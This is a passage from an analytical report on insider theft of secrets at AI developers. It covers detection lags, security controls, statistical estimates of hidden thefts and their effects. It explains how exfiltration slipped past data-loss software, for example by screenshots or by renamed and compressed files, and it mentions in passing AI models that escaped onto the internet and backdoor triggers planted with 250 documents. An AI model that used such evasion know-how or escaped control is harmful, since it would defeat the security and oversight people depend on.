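| Li, xAI | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 17 days | Routine log review | No |
| Liu, Apple | After he left in January 2026 | Not public | Unknown | Unclear; much of the evidence was on a colleague's work laptop | No |
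| Alfozan, OpenAI | About 28 September 2026, or earlier that month | About 30 September 2026 | About two days, or up to a month | Staff found the recorder | Yes |

Courts have convicted only Ding and Moniruzzaman. A judge made provisional findings about Cohen, and the other four rows are based on allegations.

Ding's case has the best-documented delay between theft and discovery. The Justice Department dates his first upload to 21 May 2022, and Google learned of the uploads 587 days later, on 29 December 2023, although its software had logged them from the start.

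If Google had searched Ding's full history when it questioned him on 8 December 2023 (day 566), it would have found the earlier uploads only three weeks sooner, but it might have recovered the files before he made another copy. The search would have been too late to stop those uploads, which had ended on 2 May, 241 days before Google found them.

The two-day lag at OpenAI is less certain because it applies to only one recorder. If prosecutors are right that Alfozan recorded throughout September, the first recording could have gone unnoticed for up to 29 days. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that before his arrest he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder unattended in another room.

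### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention software checks files as they leave a laptop or a company's network or cloud storage. It can look for a confidentiality label, search the text for certain words, or compare the file with known secret documents. It also records where the file is going. Depending on the company's rules, it then logs the transfer, alerts an analyst or blocks the file.

The software compares documents by computing short codes called fingerprints. If it makes one fingerprint for the whole file, changing a single character usually defeats the match. If it makes fingerprints for many short passages, it can recognise a copied paragraph in a new file. Neither method works on a screenshot unless the software first turns the picture into text.

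Ding pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This removed the labels and author names that Google's software relied on. Fingerprints of passages in the files might have caught the text he pasted, though probably not his screenshots. It is unclear whether Google used such fingerprints.

In Li's case, the software recorded the copying, but xAI found the record only in a later review. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI* describes an allegation that Li uploaded the source code to personal accounts on iCloud (Apple's storage service) and GitHub (a site for storing and sharing code). Blocking uploads to personal accounts could have stopped the alleged uploads. A rule that checked only file contents might have failed, since xAI says he renamed and compressed the files. Software can open an ordinary compressed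 file, but not an encrypted one without the key.

This kind of software cannot detect photographs of a screen, so it would have missed the ones allegedly taken in the Iran case. The alert on Cohen's Slack messages covered only part of what she took. The software also could not have detected Alfozan's recorder, because recording speech does not involve a file transfer.

### Behaviour alerts

Behaviour alerts flag unusual activity, regardless of what a file contains. The software builds a baseline from how often a person downloads documents, where they log in from and what their colleagues do, then rates departures from it as higher risk.

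The number of false alarms makes theft hard to detect. If a rule wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the six million transfers Google recorded each day, analysts would have 60 false alarms to check daily. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents over 346 days, or roughly one in every 1.7 million transfers.

Thieves are easier to notice when software compares employees' activity with their own past behaviour. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day he took any, which might have stood out if he rarely sent anything to a personal account. Cohen opened more sales documents in three days than in the previous four months, which is the kind of change this software is designed to detect. It is less effective against an employee who copies a few files every week, because it may come to treat this as normal.

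Some alerts combine several kinds of records, such as the comparison of badge scans and logins that should have flagged Ding in December 2023. That alert would have come too late to prevent the uploads he was charged over, but it could have given Google a reason to doubt him on the day he signed a statement that he had destroyed the files.

ABC News reports that Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to ask repeatedly about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Cameras also allegedly recorded him near the executive conference room about six times in September. A system that linked his questions to the footage might have prompted someone to check the room. But new employees and people who organise meetings also ask such questions, so an alert for each of them would soon produce more false alarms than the security team would tolerate.

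### Access restricted by project

Restricting access by project lets employees open only the material they need for their current work. This limits how much one insider can take and makes attempts to open other material easier to notice. It does not prevent or reveal the theft of material that an employee is allowed to open.

Google's access controls let Ding see information about its supercomputers' hardware, although he developed software for GPUs and much of what he took concerned TPUs. Narrower permissions might have kept him from some of the chip specifications, but probably not from the documents about GPU systems, which were closer to his work.

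Li allegedly took xAI's entire source code, so narrower access could have reduced that loss considerably, though it is hard to estimate by how much because an engineer who trains models may need a large part of the code. Splitting OpenAI's internal forum into closed groups by project might also have reduced what the hacker saw there in 2023.

Alfozan's case shows that barring someone from a room does little without a lock to enforce the rule. He was not allowed to use the conference room, but he allegedly got in and installed the recorder when the room had no camera. According to ABC News, OpenAI added a camera after finding the recorder, and it filmed him entering again. By then the company may have left the room open to see who would return.

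### Limits on outbound traffic

A company can also use a "deny by default" firewall rule, which blocks its computers from connecting to any outside service that nobody has specifically approved. This rule is easier to enforce on the servers that train models, which need few outside connections, than on employees' laptops.

The rule depends on distinguishing permitted from forbidden uses of the same service. Blocking iCloud would have closed one of the routes Li allegedly used. GitHub is harder to block because many engineers use it for work, so the company would have to allow its own GitHub accounts and refuse personal ones. The problem was even harder for Google, because Ding uploaded its documents to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, which Google could hardly block its staff from using.

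Network controls, such as a firewall between the office and the internet, would not detect or block a transfer that avoids the company's network. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleges that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby Apple devices. Software on the laptop could have disabled AirDrop or recorded its use.

Companies can also limit how fast data leaves a guarded system. This works much better for model weights than for other secrets. Suppose that a connection carries no more than 10 million bits a second:

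- A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so it would take 800,000 seconds to send, or a little over nine days. The security team would have time to notice.
- A 100-megabyte archive of source code is 800 million bits. It would take 80 seconds.

A short training recipe would pass almost instantly.

### Checks when staff resign

A resignation gives the security team a reason to look at one employee among thousands. The team can search that person's recent file transfers, disable their logins, collect their devices and ask about anything suspicious before they leave.

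xAI might have gained the most from such a check. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, due to start on 19 August, when he resigned. A search of his logs on the day he resigned could have found the transfer 14 days earlier, while he still worked there and before he signed his exit statement. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* notes that xAI had helped him sell shares because it wanted to keep him. The company may therefore have had no suspicion of him until he gave notice.

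The same check would have worked with Ding only if Google had searched far enough back. His last upload before the December one came 238 days before he resigned, so a review of his final 30 or 90 days would have found only the December upload, which Google already knew about. To find the whole theft, investigators needed more than 19 months of records, which Google had kept.

Ending a departing employee's access matters as much as reviewing their past activity. Techopedia's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Trade Secrets* says engineer Chang Liu allegedly "never logged out" of Apple's systems. If Apple is right, collecting his work laptop and cancelling all his logins on his last day would probably have prevented the downloads, although the software bug he allegedly used might have kept some access open.

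These checks would not have exposed Alfozan, who had not resigned. Planned leave and one-way tickets are too common among innocent employees to justify a search, and an employer would not normally know about the tickets. Signed statements are also weak protection. Ding's was false, and if the allegations against Li and the engineer in the Iran case are true, theirs were too. A false statement can later help the company in court as evidence of concealment.

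### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, citing unnamed people close to the company. It had begun the year before and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) summarises the main measures:

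- OpenAI restricted sensitive projects to small groups, a practice staff called "information tenting". Before discussing a project, employees had to confirm that the other person was in the same "tent".
- It kept much of its proprietary technology on isolated computers without a connection to outside networks.
- It blocked systems from reaching the internet without specific approval, chiefly to protect model weights.
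- It required a fingerprint to enter certain rooms in San Francisco.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also mentions stricter staff vetting. OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

The DeepSeek episode was an odd reason to tighten controls on employees. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. Project restrictions and fingerprint locks would not prevent this, because a competitor can do it as an ordinary customer, without a source inside the company or access to its network.

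Events in 2026 showed that the measures had gaps. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's core source code, so at least that code was not fully isolated. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped onto the internet. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, the month the changes became public. Better vetting before hiring might not have helped in his case, because the alleged messages about a job in Saudi Arabia continued into 2026.

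Despite these failures, the measures may have helped. Tighter access may be one reason OpenAI found no sign that Alfozan had taken weights or source code, though he may never have tried.

### Company standards and RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND published five security levels for protecting model weights. Each is defined by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who attack whatever looks easy;
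3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations;
5. those organisations' highest-priority operations.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3, a security standard in its policy for dangerous AI capabilities, to a model in May 2025. The standard was meant to protect model weights from criminal hackers, corporate spies and most employees. Just before it took effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request more access. Measures under the standard included requiring a second person to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

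The exclusions leave the 2025 standard short of RAND's third level, which covers insiders in general. The first exclusion is a large one because the people who work with weights are the best placed to steal them. Anthropic may still have defences against the excluded groups, but it did not promise that the standard would stop them. It revises its policy periodically, and a later version may change the exclusions.

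The September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, recommends one of RAND's security levels for a model's weights based on what the model can do. It recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't replace the company's ordinary controls on employees. The indictment describes those controls only as they were during Ding's employment, when people working on sensitive projects often received extra security training.

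OpenAI's isolated computers and traffic limits resemble measures that RAND recommends. That is not enough to assign the company one of RAND's security levels, because the levels depend on whether the defences would stop an attacker. To assign one, outsiders would need results from tests that include an employee trying to get the model weights out.

The levels for weights do not cover the designs, source code and conversations at issue in these cases, so even a company at the fifth level could lose them.

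### What tighter controls cost

The most direct drawback of these controls is slower research. An engineer who cannot read another team's work may repeat a failed experiment or miss a method that would solve their problem. Requiring approval for each outside connection also delays people who need a new tool or dataset. The reports of OpenAI's changes include no measurements of these losses at an AI company, so it is difficult to say whether they outweigh the thefts the controls prevent.

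There is better evidence that the controls made discussion less open. While OpenAI was developing a model it called Strawberry, it told staff not to talk about it in open office areas unless everyone present was authorised to know. One employee, quoted by Cryptopolitan, called the restrictions "very tight" and said, "you either had everything or nothing." This suggests a fault in how the company divided access, as well as a general drawback of secrecy. With access divided this way, some employees will get more than they need because they couldn't work otherwise.

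Closed groups can also make a company less safe if they exclude the people who check its work. A safety researcher who cannot discuss a project with its engineers may learn about a problem late. Companies could reduce this risk by giving reviewers access to several projects, but those reviewers could then take more confidential material than almost anyone else.

Insiders and observers cited by Cryptopolitan worried that OpenAI's measures could alienate employees of Asian descent or subject people to extra scrutiny because of their nationality. Supporters of stricter screening can reply that foreign governments do pressure their citizens and relatives at home. That is a reason to protect employees from pressure and ask about undisclosed outside jobs, but a poor one for treating a nationality as a warning sign, since nearly everyone who shares it will be innocent.

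The cases also provided more useful signals than nationality, such as a burst of uploads to a personal account or heavy copying just before a resignation. A company can set alerts for such conduct by any employee, but it still has to ensure that analysts don't investigate the same alert more aggressively when the employee has a Chinese or Saudi passport.

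## How often does insider theft happen, and how much of it is caught?

Nobody appears to have measured how often insiders steal from AI companies, and the known cases alone are not enough to estimate a rate. A theft becomes publicly known only if the company notices it and somebody discloses it. The few known cases could be most of the thefts that have happened, if companies nearly always catch thieves and go to court, or a small fraction of hundreds, if they rarely do either. Evidence from lawsuits, espionage and corporate fraud narrows this only a little and still leaves a wide range, from about a dozen to about 300 thefts of important technical material from AI developers since 2023.

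### From known cases to actual thefts

Let N be the number of thefts that actually happen, d the chance that the company detects any one of them, and r the chance that a detected theft becomes public. The number of public cases to expect, K, is then:

K = N × d × r, so N = K ÷ (d × r)

Suppose there are five public cases. If companies detect half of all thefts (d = 0.5) and a quarter of the detected ones become public (r = 0.25), one theft in eight becomes public, and five cases imply 40 thefts. If both chances are one in ten, only one theft in a hundred becomes public, and the same five cases imply 500. These figures are illustrations and not estimates. Other values of d and r give the following totals, again for five public cases:

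| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 11 | 20 | 100 |
| r = 0.25 | 22 | 40 | 200 |
| r = 0.1 | 56 | 100 | 500 |

Randy Trzeciak estimated that companies handle about three in four malicious insider incidents internally. That would put r at roughly 0.25 or below, since some of the remaining quarter never become public either. For AI companies, r could be somewhat higher because journalists follow them closely, or lower because several are private and have fewer duties to disclose. There is no comparable figure for d, because a company cannot count the thefts it missed.

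The small number of cases also makes any estimate uncertain. Even if we knew that exactly one theft in eight becomes public, a count of five would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a long-run average of 1.6 to 11.7 public cases, or 13 to 93 thefts.

The formula also treats every theft as equally easy to catch, which is unrealistic. A company is more likely to search its logs and sue when an engineer copies a code base and joins a competitor the next week than when one photographs a few pages a month and stays in the job. Suppose there are 20 conspicuous thefts, each with a one-in-five chance of becoming public, and 100 quiet ones, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. On average, the conspicuous thefts produce four public cases and the quiet ones produce one. Someone who applied the one-in-five chance to all five cases would estimate 25 thefts when there had been 120.

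Most of the known insiders were conspicuous because they were leaving for a competitor or a start-up, so their cases are a poor guide to employees who steal secrets and stay in their jobs.

### Thefts that nobody has found yet

Companies will eventually discover some recent thefts that they have not found yet. Suppose that thefts that are eventually discovered begin at a steady rate, and that the time from start to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. Each month, a theft that is still hidden then has about an 8% chance of being discovered, however old it is. The chance that the company has already discovered a theft begun t months ago is 1 − e^(−t/12), which is about 8% after one month and 63% after a year.

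Averaged over every starting date in the past year, the chance is about 37%. The general formula for thefts begun over the past T months, with a mean lag of m months, is:

share found so far = 1 − (m ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

When m and T are both 12, this reduces to e^(−1), or 37%. Over three years the share rises to 68%, because the older thefts have had more time to surface. If all five public cases came from thefts begun in the past year, the first estimate above would rise from 40 thefts to about 109.

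The share of the past year's detectable thefts that companies have already found depends heavily on the mean lag between theft and discovery, which is unknown. If the mean were 17 days, the lag in xAI's case against Xuechen Li, companies would have found about 95% of them. If it were 587 days, the lag in Linwei Ding's case at Google, they would have found about 26%.

The average of the known lags between theft and discovery understates the true average, because recent data over-represent quick discoveries. For example, a theft begun last January can appear in a count made this December only if it was discovered in under a year.

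After a company discovers a theft, more time passes before the public hears of it. Palantir sued eight months after its alert. A newspaper reported OpenAI's 2023 forum breach, which was an intrusion rather than an insider theft, about 15 months after the company told staff at a meeting. AI companies probably know today about some thefts that the public will hear of in 2027 or 2028.

### What counts as a theft?

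The number of public cases depends heavily on what is counted. The count below covers people named or described in cases that have become public since 2023, including cases at companies that use AI but do not develop large models.

| What counts | People publicly accused | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping, copying or recording any confidential work material | More than a dozen | Two: Ding and Mohammad Moniruzzaman, the former Valeo engineer |
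| Copying code or designs used to train or run large AI models | Three: Ding, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture | One: Ding |
| Passing such material to a competitor or a foreign state | At least one: Li, allegedly in a presentation to OpenAI | None |

Insider theft may be quite common under the broadest definition, which includes people who left old work chats on their phones, but nobody has proved a single case under the narrowest. People who disagree about whether it is "common" may be using different definitions in this table.

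According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is reassuring only if such a theft would probably have become public. Ten thefts would have a 26% chance of producing no public case if one in eight thefts became public, and a 90% chance if only one in a hundred did. d is probably higher for weights than for documents because weights are easier to guard, but r may be no higher.

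### How many people could have stolen something?

Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, usually the employee-year (one person employed for one year). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but it was much smaller in 2023, so multiplying 5,300 by three years would overstate the opportunity for theft.

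Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developers together employed an average of 20,000 AI staff over three years, or 60,000 employee-years. Forty thefts would then be one per 1,500 employee-years, and 500 thefts would be one per 120.

The rate is lower if the count includes everyone who could open the files. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors had access to many of the documents in his case. Adding them would bring the total to 540,000 employee-years, and 40 thefts would be one for every 13,500 employee-years. This larger total is better for judging how many people a company has to watch, while the smaller one is better for judging how risky AI researchers are.

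The number of departures might be a better denominator than either. Many of the known insiders copied files shortly before or after they resigned, so the risk seems to be concentrated in those weeks. A company could have a low rate of theft per employee-year because few people had left yet, and that rate could rise sharply when more did. Companies rarely publish how many of their technical staff leave.

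### Lawsuits and arrests

Trade-secret owners filed a record 1,500-plus misappropriation suits in US federal district courts in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*, which uses data from the company's legal-analytics service, Lex Machina. LexisNexis' *Leading Practitioners Break Down Record Surge in Trade Secret Litigation* puts the increase over 2024 at roughly 20%. Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026) reports a much faster rise in California's federal courts, from 120 to 208. California therefore accounts for about a third of the national increase.

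These totals include every industry and every type of secret, from recipes to customer lists, so they don't show whether AI companies, many of which are in California, account for the state's rise. Each suit is also an allegation, and owners may sue more often without any change in theft. For instance, the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Quintara in August 2025 eased the demands on owners early in a case, which may have made federal court more attractive late in the year.

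Even a perfect count of lawsuits would give only the product of N, d and r, so a 20% rise could come from any of the three. The figures do show that the few AI cases are a very small part of American trade-secret litigation.

Federal prosecutors have charged trade-secret theft in only two of the publicly known cases at AI developers, Ding's and that of the engineers accused of taking processor secrets to Iran. In July 2026, the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% increase in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). These figures are hard to use as a measure of insider theft at AI companies because nobody has said how many of the arrests, if any, involved those companies, and because the number of arrests also depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to this work.

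### How long do spies go undetected?

Governments have looked for disloyal insiders for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have studied the ones they caught. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, used public sources to build a database of Americans who spied against their country. A 2002 edition analysed 150 cases since 1947, History News Network reported. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the series by more than a decade.

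The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. used the centre's data to rank spies by the time between their first espionage and their arrest. According to its *Worst Cases of Espionage in US History* (2023), most of the spies who were caught had been active for only a few years, but some had spied for decades. One of them, the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The durations are approximate because most of the starting dates are estimates.

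These studies measure how long it took to catch the spies who were caught, so they can't show how many escaped. Taylor and Snow, who recorded the duration of espionage in a similar study of American spies, state that it leaves out undetected traitors. A study that ends in 2015 also omits anyone who started spying in 2010 and will be caught in 2030. Both omissions make the typical time to detection look shorter than it is.

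The 2002 report noted that government records contain more espionage cases than it could describe, because the others are classified. Some cases therefore stay secret even when the state catches the spy, so r is below 1 here as well.

The comparison applies best to an insider at an AI company who works for a foreign intelligence service. Such a person may be trained and patient, with no plan to leave, and could go undetected for years. AI companies have less power than governments to investigate their staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, states that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient against insider threats.

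AI companies have an advantage over the agencies that employed Cold War spies because an upload from a company laptop can remain in a log for years, as Ding's did, while an employee who copied paper files in 1985 might have left no trace. Most of the insiders in the known AI cases also behaved quite unlike trained spies. Moniruzzaman, for instance, was exposed when he shared his screen. It probably takes less time to catch people like him than it took to catch the spies.

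### How economists estimated hidden fraud

Research on corporate fraud has gone further, because economists found a way to estimate how many offences had stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny, which made any fraud they were already committing much more likely to be found.

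The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been neither more nor less fraudulent than other large companies. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, p the normal chance of exposure, and q the higher chance for Andersen's former clients. Then:

- the share of ordinary companies exposed is f × p;
- the share of Andersen's former clients exposed is f × q;
- dividing the ordinary share by the Andersen share gives p ÷ q, and the unknown f disappears.

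Suppose, using invented numbers, that frauds were exposed at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, which received extra scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed every fraud, the normal chance of exposure would be one-third. If it missed some, the normal chance would be lower. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the detection rate and a lower limit on the share of fraud that stays hidden.

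Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Even with a good natural experiment, the estimates changed a fair amount between versions. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies engaged in fraud.

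The main weakness is the assumption that the two groups were equally honest. If Andersen was a lax auditor and dishonest companies preferred it, some of the extra cases came from more fraud rather than better detection. The normal detection rate would then be higher than a third.

The fraud data cover cases that became public, so the one-third figure corresponds to d × r, the share of cases both detected and made public, rather than to d alone. If the same fraction applied to AI companies, five known thefts would imply at least 15 in all. The draft's figure of a quarter would imply at least 20.

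The figure for trade secrets may well be different. In corporate fraud, the culprits are often the company's own managers, who control the records. A company whose secret is stolen wants to find the thief, which should make d higher. But a fraud at a listed company harms shareholders, who can sue, and false accounts often become harder to sustain as the money runs out. A company still has its design after someone copies it, so shareholders may never notice the theft. If Trzeciak's figure is even roughly right for AI companies, r alone is below a third and d × r is lower still, so one-third is probably too optimistic.

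*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part in exposing them, and the obvious watchdogs (investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission) did not dominate. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward. These findings fit the AI cases, in which outsiders and former colleagues exposed some thefts that security software had missed. They also suggest that d depends partly on whether a new employer's staff would report a colleague who arrived with stolen files, which they have little financial reason to do.

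### Why surveys by security companies need caution

Companies that sell monitoring software publish surveys of insider incidents, but these have several problems as evidence of how often insider theft happens. Companies that have just had an incident may be more willing to respond. The word "incident" may cover an employee who sends a spreadsheet to the wrong address as well as one who sells a design, so a high total can mostly reflect carelessness. The vendors also benefit if readers conclude that they need monitoring software.

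Even a well-run survey couldn't measure how often insider theft happens, because respondents can report only the incidents their companies detected. It could help estimate the share of detected incidents that become public. There are so few AI developers that one large company's refusal to answer could change the result.

### Who says theft is common?

No AI company, government agency or research group appears to have published an estimate of how many insider thefts happen at AI developers each year. The statements from 2025 and 2026 are about attempts, motives and weak defences.

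Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the most quoted claims about the theft of AI secrets in March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, he said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are "a few lines of code", that he was sure people were trying to steal them, and that "they may be succeeding". He was speculating about their success, and he was asking the government for more help.

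When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it wrote in its regulatory filing that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A company can be held liable for false statements in such a filing, so the claim that impostors have applied deserves some weight. But companies also list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic did not say that it had hired any impostors or lost anything to them.

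Former officials told a House Intelligence Committee hearing that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith argued that Chinese intelligence has every reason to follow American innovation from government laboratories into private companies. His argument about motive is sound, but we can't infer from it how often theft happens.

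Other evidence suggests that thefts would have been easy to miss, at least until recently. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, found minimal security measures at AI labs and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter as saying that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Poor security lowers d and makes theft easier, so it is a reason to put N higher, though it isn't evidence of any particular theft.

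Companies are also spending money on the problem. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforce data, for people hired into counterintelligence roles:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

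Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Such high pay suggests that firms think the danger is real, but they may be responding to a few alarming cases, government pressure or their own rapid growth. The new staff should also raise d, so a rise in public cases in 2027 could mean that companies are catching more thieves, even if theft itself has stayed level or fallen.

### The case for doubt

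Prosecutors have yet to win a lasting espionage conviction over an AI company's secrets. The trial judge set aside the jury's espionage verdict against Ding, and the government is appealing. Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, is charged with illegal recording rather than espionage.

Nvidia's recent scandal is another example of strong suspicion with little public evidence of a theft. Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive in November 2026 after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at a company called Megaspeed. Ma writes that, according to reports, US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her and that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think that the company lost any secrets.

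Public warnings sometimes go beyond the evidence. In April 2026 a former CIA officer told senators that a Google engineer, Ding, had stolen AI secrets for China and used the technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Ding did found a company, but his lawyers denied that he had ever used the documents.

Claims of "industrial-scale" theft often concern something other than insider theft, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A memo by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted by Williams in The Spectator, used the phrase for distillation. Anthropic said it found 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The people behind those accounts did not need an insider, so these figures should not be included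 in an estimate of insider theft.

Many of the people who warn about theft stand to gain from those warnings. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, said that states target the biggest technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, Constantin reported. AI companies that ask for government protection also benefit if officials regard their work as a strategic asset. But the same companies have reasons to play theft down, since investors and customers do not like to hear that secrets have leaked. It is hard to say which interest is stronger.

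It is also unclear how much China wants American models. Andrew Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on relations with China, called Chinese incentives to steal US AI technology "mixed". China has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips. Its developers may also fear sabotage, because studies have found that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Lohn still thought China was certainly taking active steps to acquire the technology. The fear of sabotage applies mainly to finished models, because engineers can read and check a chip design or a training method for themselves.

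Few cases of insider theft have been proven, but that does not show that theft is rare. Companies may miss most thefts and keep quiet about the rest.

### What range does the evidence support?

The middle definition, copying code or designs used to train or run large AI models, is probably the most useful. Three people have been publicly accused of this, so K is 3. If r is no higher than 0.25, there were at least 12 thefts even if companies detected every one, and at least 24 if they detected half. If d and r are both 0.1, there were 300.

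A total in the dozens since 2023 seems easiest to defend, but this is a judgement, and the evidence does not rule out the rest of the range. The accusations against Li and Fraiture are unproven, and counting only Ding's case would lower the range to between 4 and 100. Thefts that companies have not yet found would raise the range, as would many quiet thefts by people who never resign. The upper limit is especially uncertain because no published test shows that AI companies catch even one insider in ten.

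The share of insider theft that is caught is no better known than how often it happens. A company might detect most bulk uploads to personal accounts but almost no thefts by photograph or conversation, so an overall detection rate would be of little use to its security team.

Companies could measure their detection rate, d, directly by staging thefts. A trusted employee would try to take marked but harmless files by several routes, without the security team's knowledge. If the team caught 6 of 20 attempts, its detection rate would be about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%. That interval is wide, but it is much better than a guess. The result would apply only to the methods the testers tried.

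To estimate N, a company could imitate the Andersen study. It would take a random sample of, say, 500 former employees and search each person's full transfer history as thoroughly as Google eventually searched Ding's. If it found serious copying by five of them, that would suggest a rate of about 1% of departures. The company could then check how many of the five it already knew about. The search would miss copying that left no log entry, so this estimate too would be a minimum.

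Investigators can estimate how many thieves they have missed by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. Ecologists use the same technique to count animals. Suppose log reviews identified ten thieves and tips identified six, with three people on both lists. The log reviews caught three of the six people identified by tips, or half. If they also caught half of all thieves, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 13 people, so about seven remain unknown. This estimate is too low if the same careless people tend to appear on both lists.

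Estimating r would require companies to share numbers they now keep private. They could report each confirmed theft in confidence to a trade body or government office, which would publish only yearly totals, along with the number of employees and departures. The reports would need a common definition of theft, with separate counts for kept files, copied code and proven delivery to someone else. Comparing those totals with court cases and press reports would show how much of the theft companies detect becomes public.

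## Did the stolen material help those who took it or received it?

Nobody has publicly shown that material taken in any of the main cases ended up in a working AI system. Linwei Ding's start-up never became a functioning business, xAI could not show a link between its code and OpenAI's products, and no one has traced a competitor's work to the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum. This is fairly good evidence that the files helped Ding little, because investigators seized his devices and a court heard the case in detail, but it is almost no evidence about whether the forum breach helped anyone.

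### What came of the material

Judge Chhabria found that Ding had built no product from Google's documents and seemed unable to get his start-up, Zhisuan, going, according to MLex's summary of Ding's sentencing memo. Ding's lawyers had reason to stress this finding, but they are unlikely to have distorted it much because they were writing to the judge who made it.

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360 reported, referring to how Ding carried it out rather than to what he took. Ding's case is therefore weak evidence of how much the designs could have helped a large chip company with experienced staff. Ding also had little time. The FBI searched his home about seven months after he applied to the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and he worked at Google for nearly all of that period.

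MiraclePlus gave Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, seed capital in exchange for a stake, according to the State Department's account in ABC News. Its standard terms are $300,000 for 7%, which would value the whole company at about $4.3 million. But MiraclePlus offers every start-up the same terms, so the price doesn't measure what Google's designs were worth. The slide that The Wire China quoted advertised Ding's own rare experience, which he could have done without copying any files. The files may have helped him answer investors' technical questions, as prosecutors argued, which would be a modest benefit.

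When the State Department imposed sanctions in October 2026, it found that Zhisuan had knowingly "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. Since either was enough, the department did not have to find that Zhisuan had used the designs. IANS' account of the decision mentions Ding's promises to replicate Google's technology but no resulting product.

No court has found that a rival used xAI's code. Xuechen Li, the engineer accused of taking all of it, never started work at OpenAI, and the suit against OpenAI ended before anyone compared the two companies' software. Valeo's evidence against Nvidia came closer to proving use than the evidence in any other civil case. A judge thought it strong enough to put to a jury, but the companies settled before the trial.

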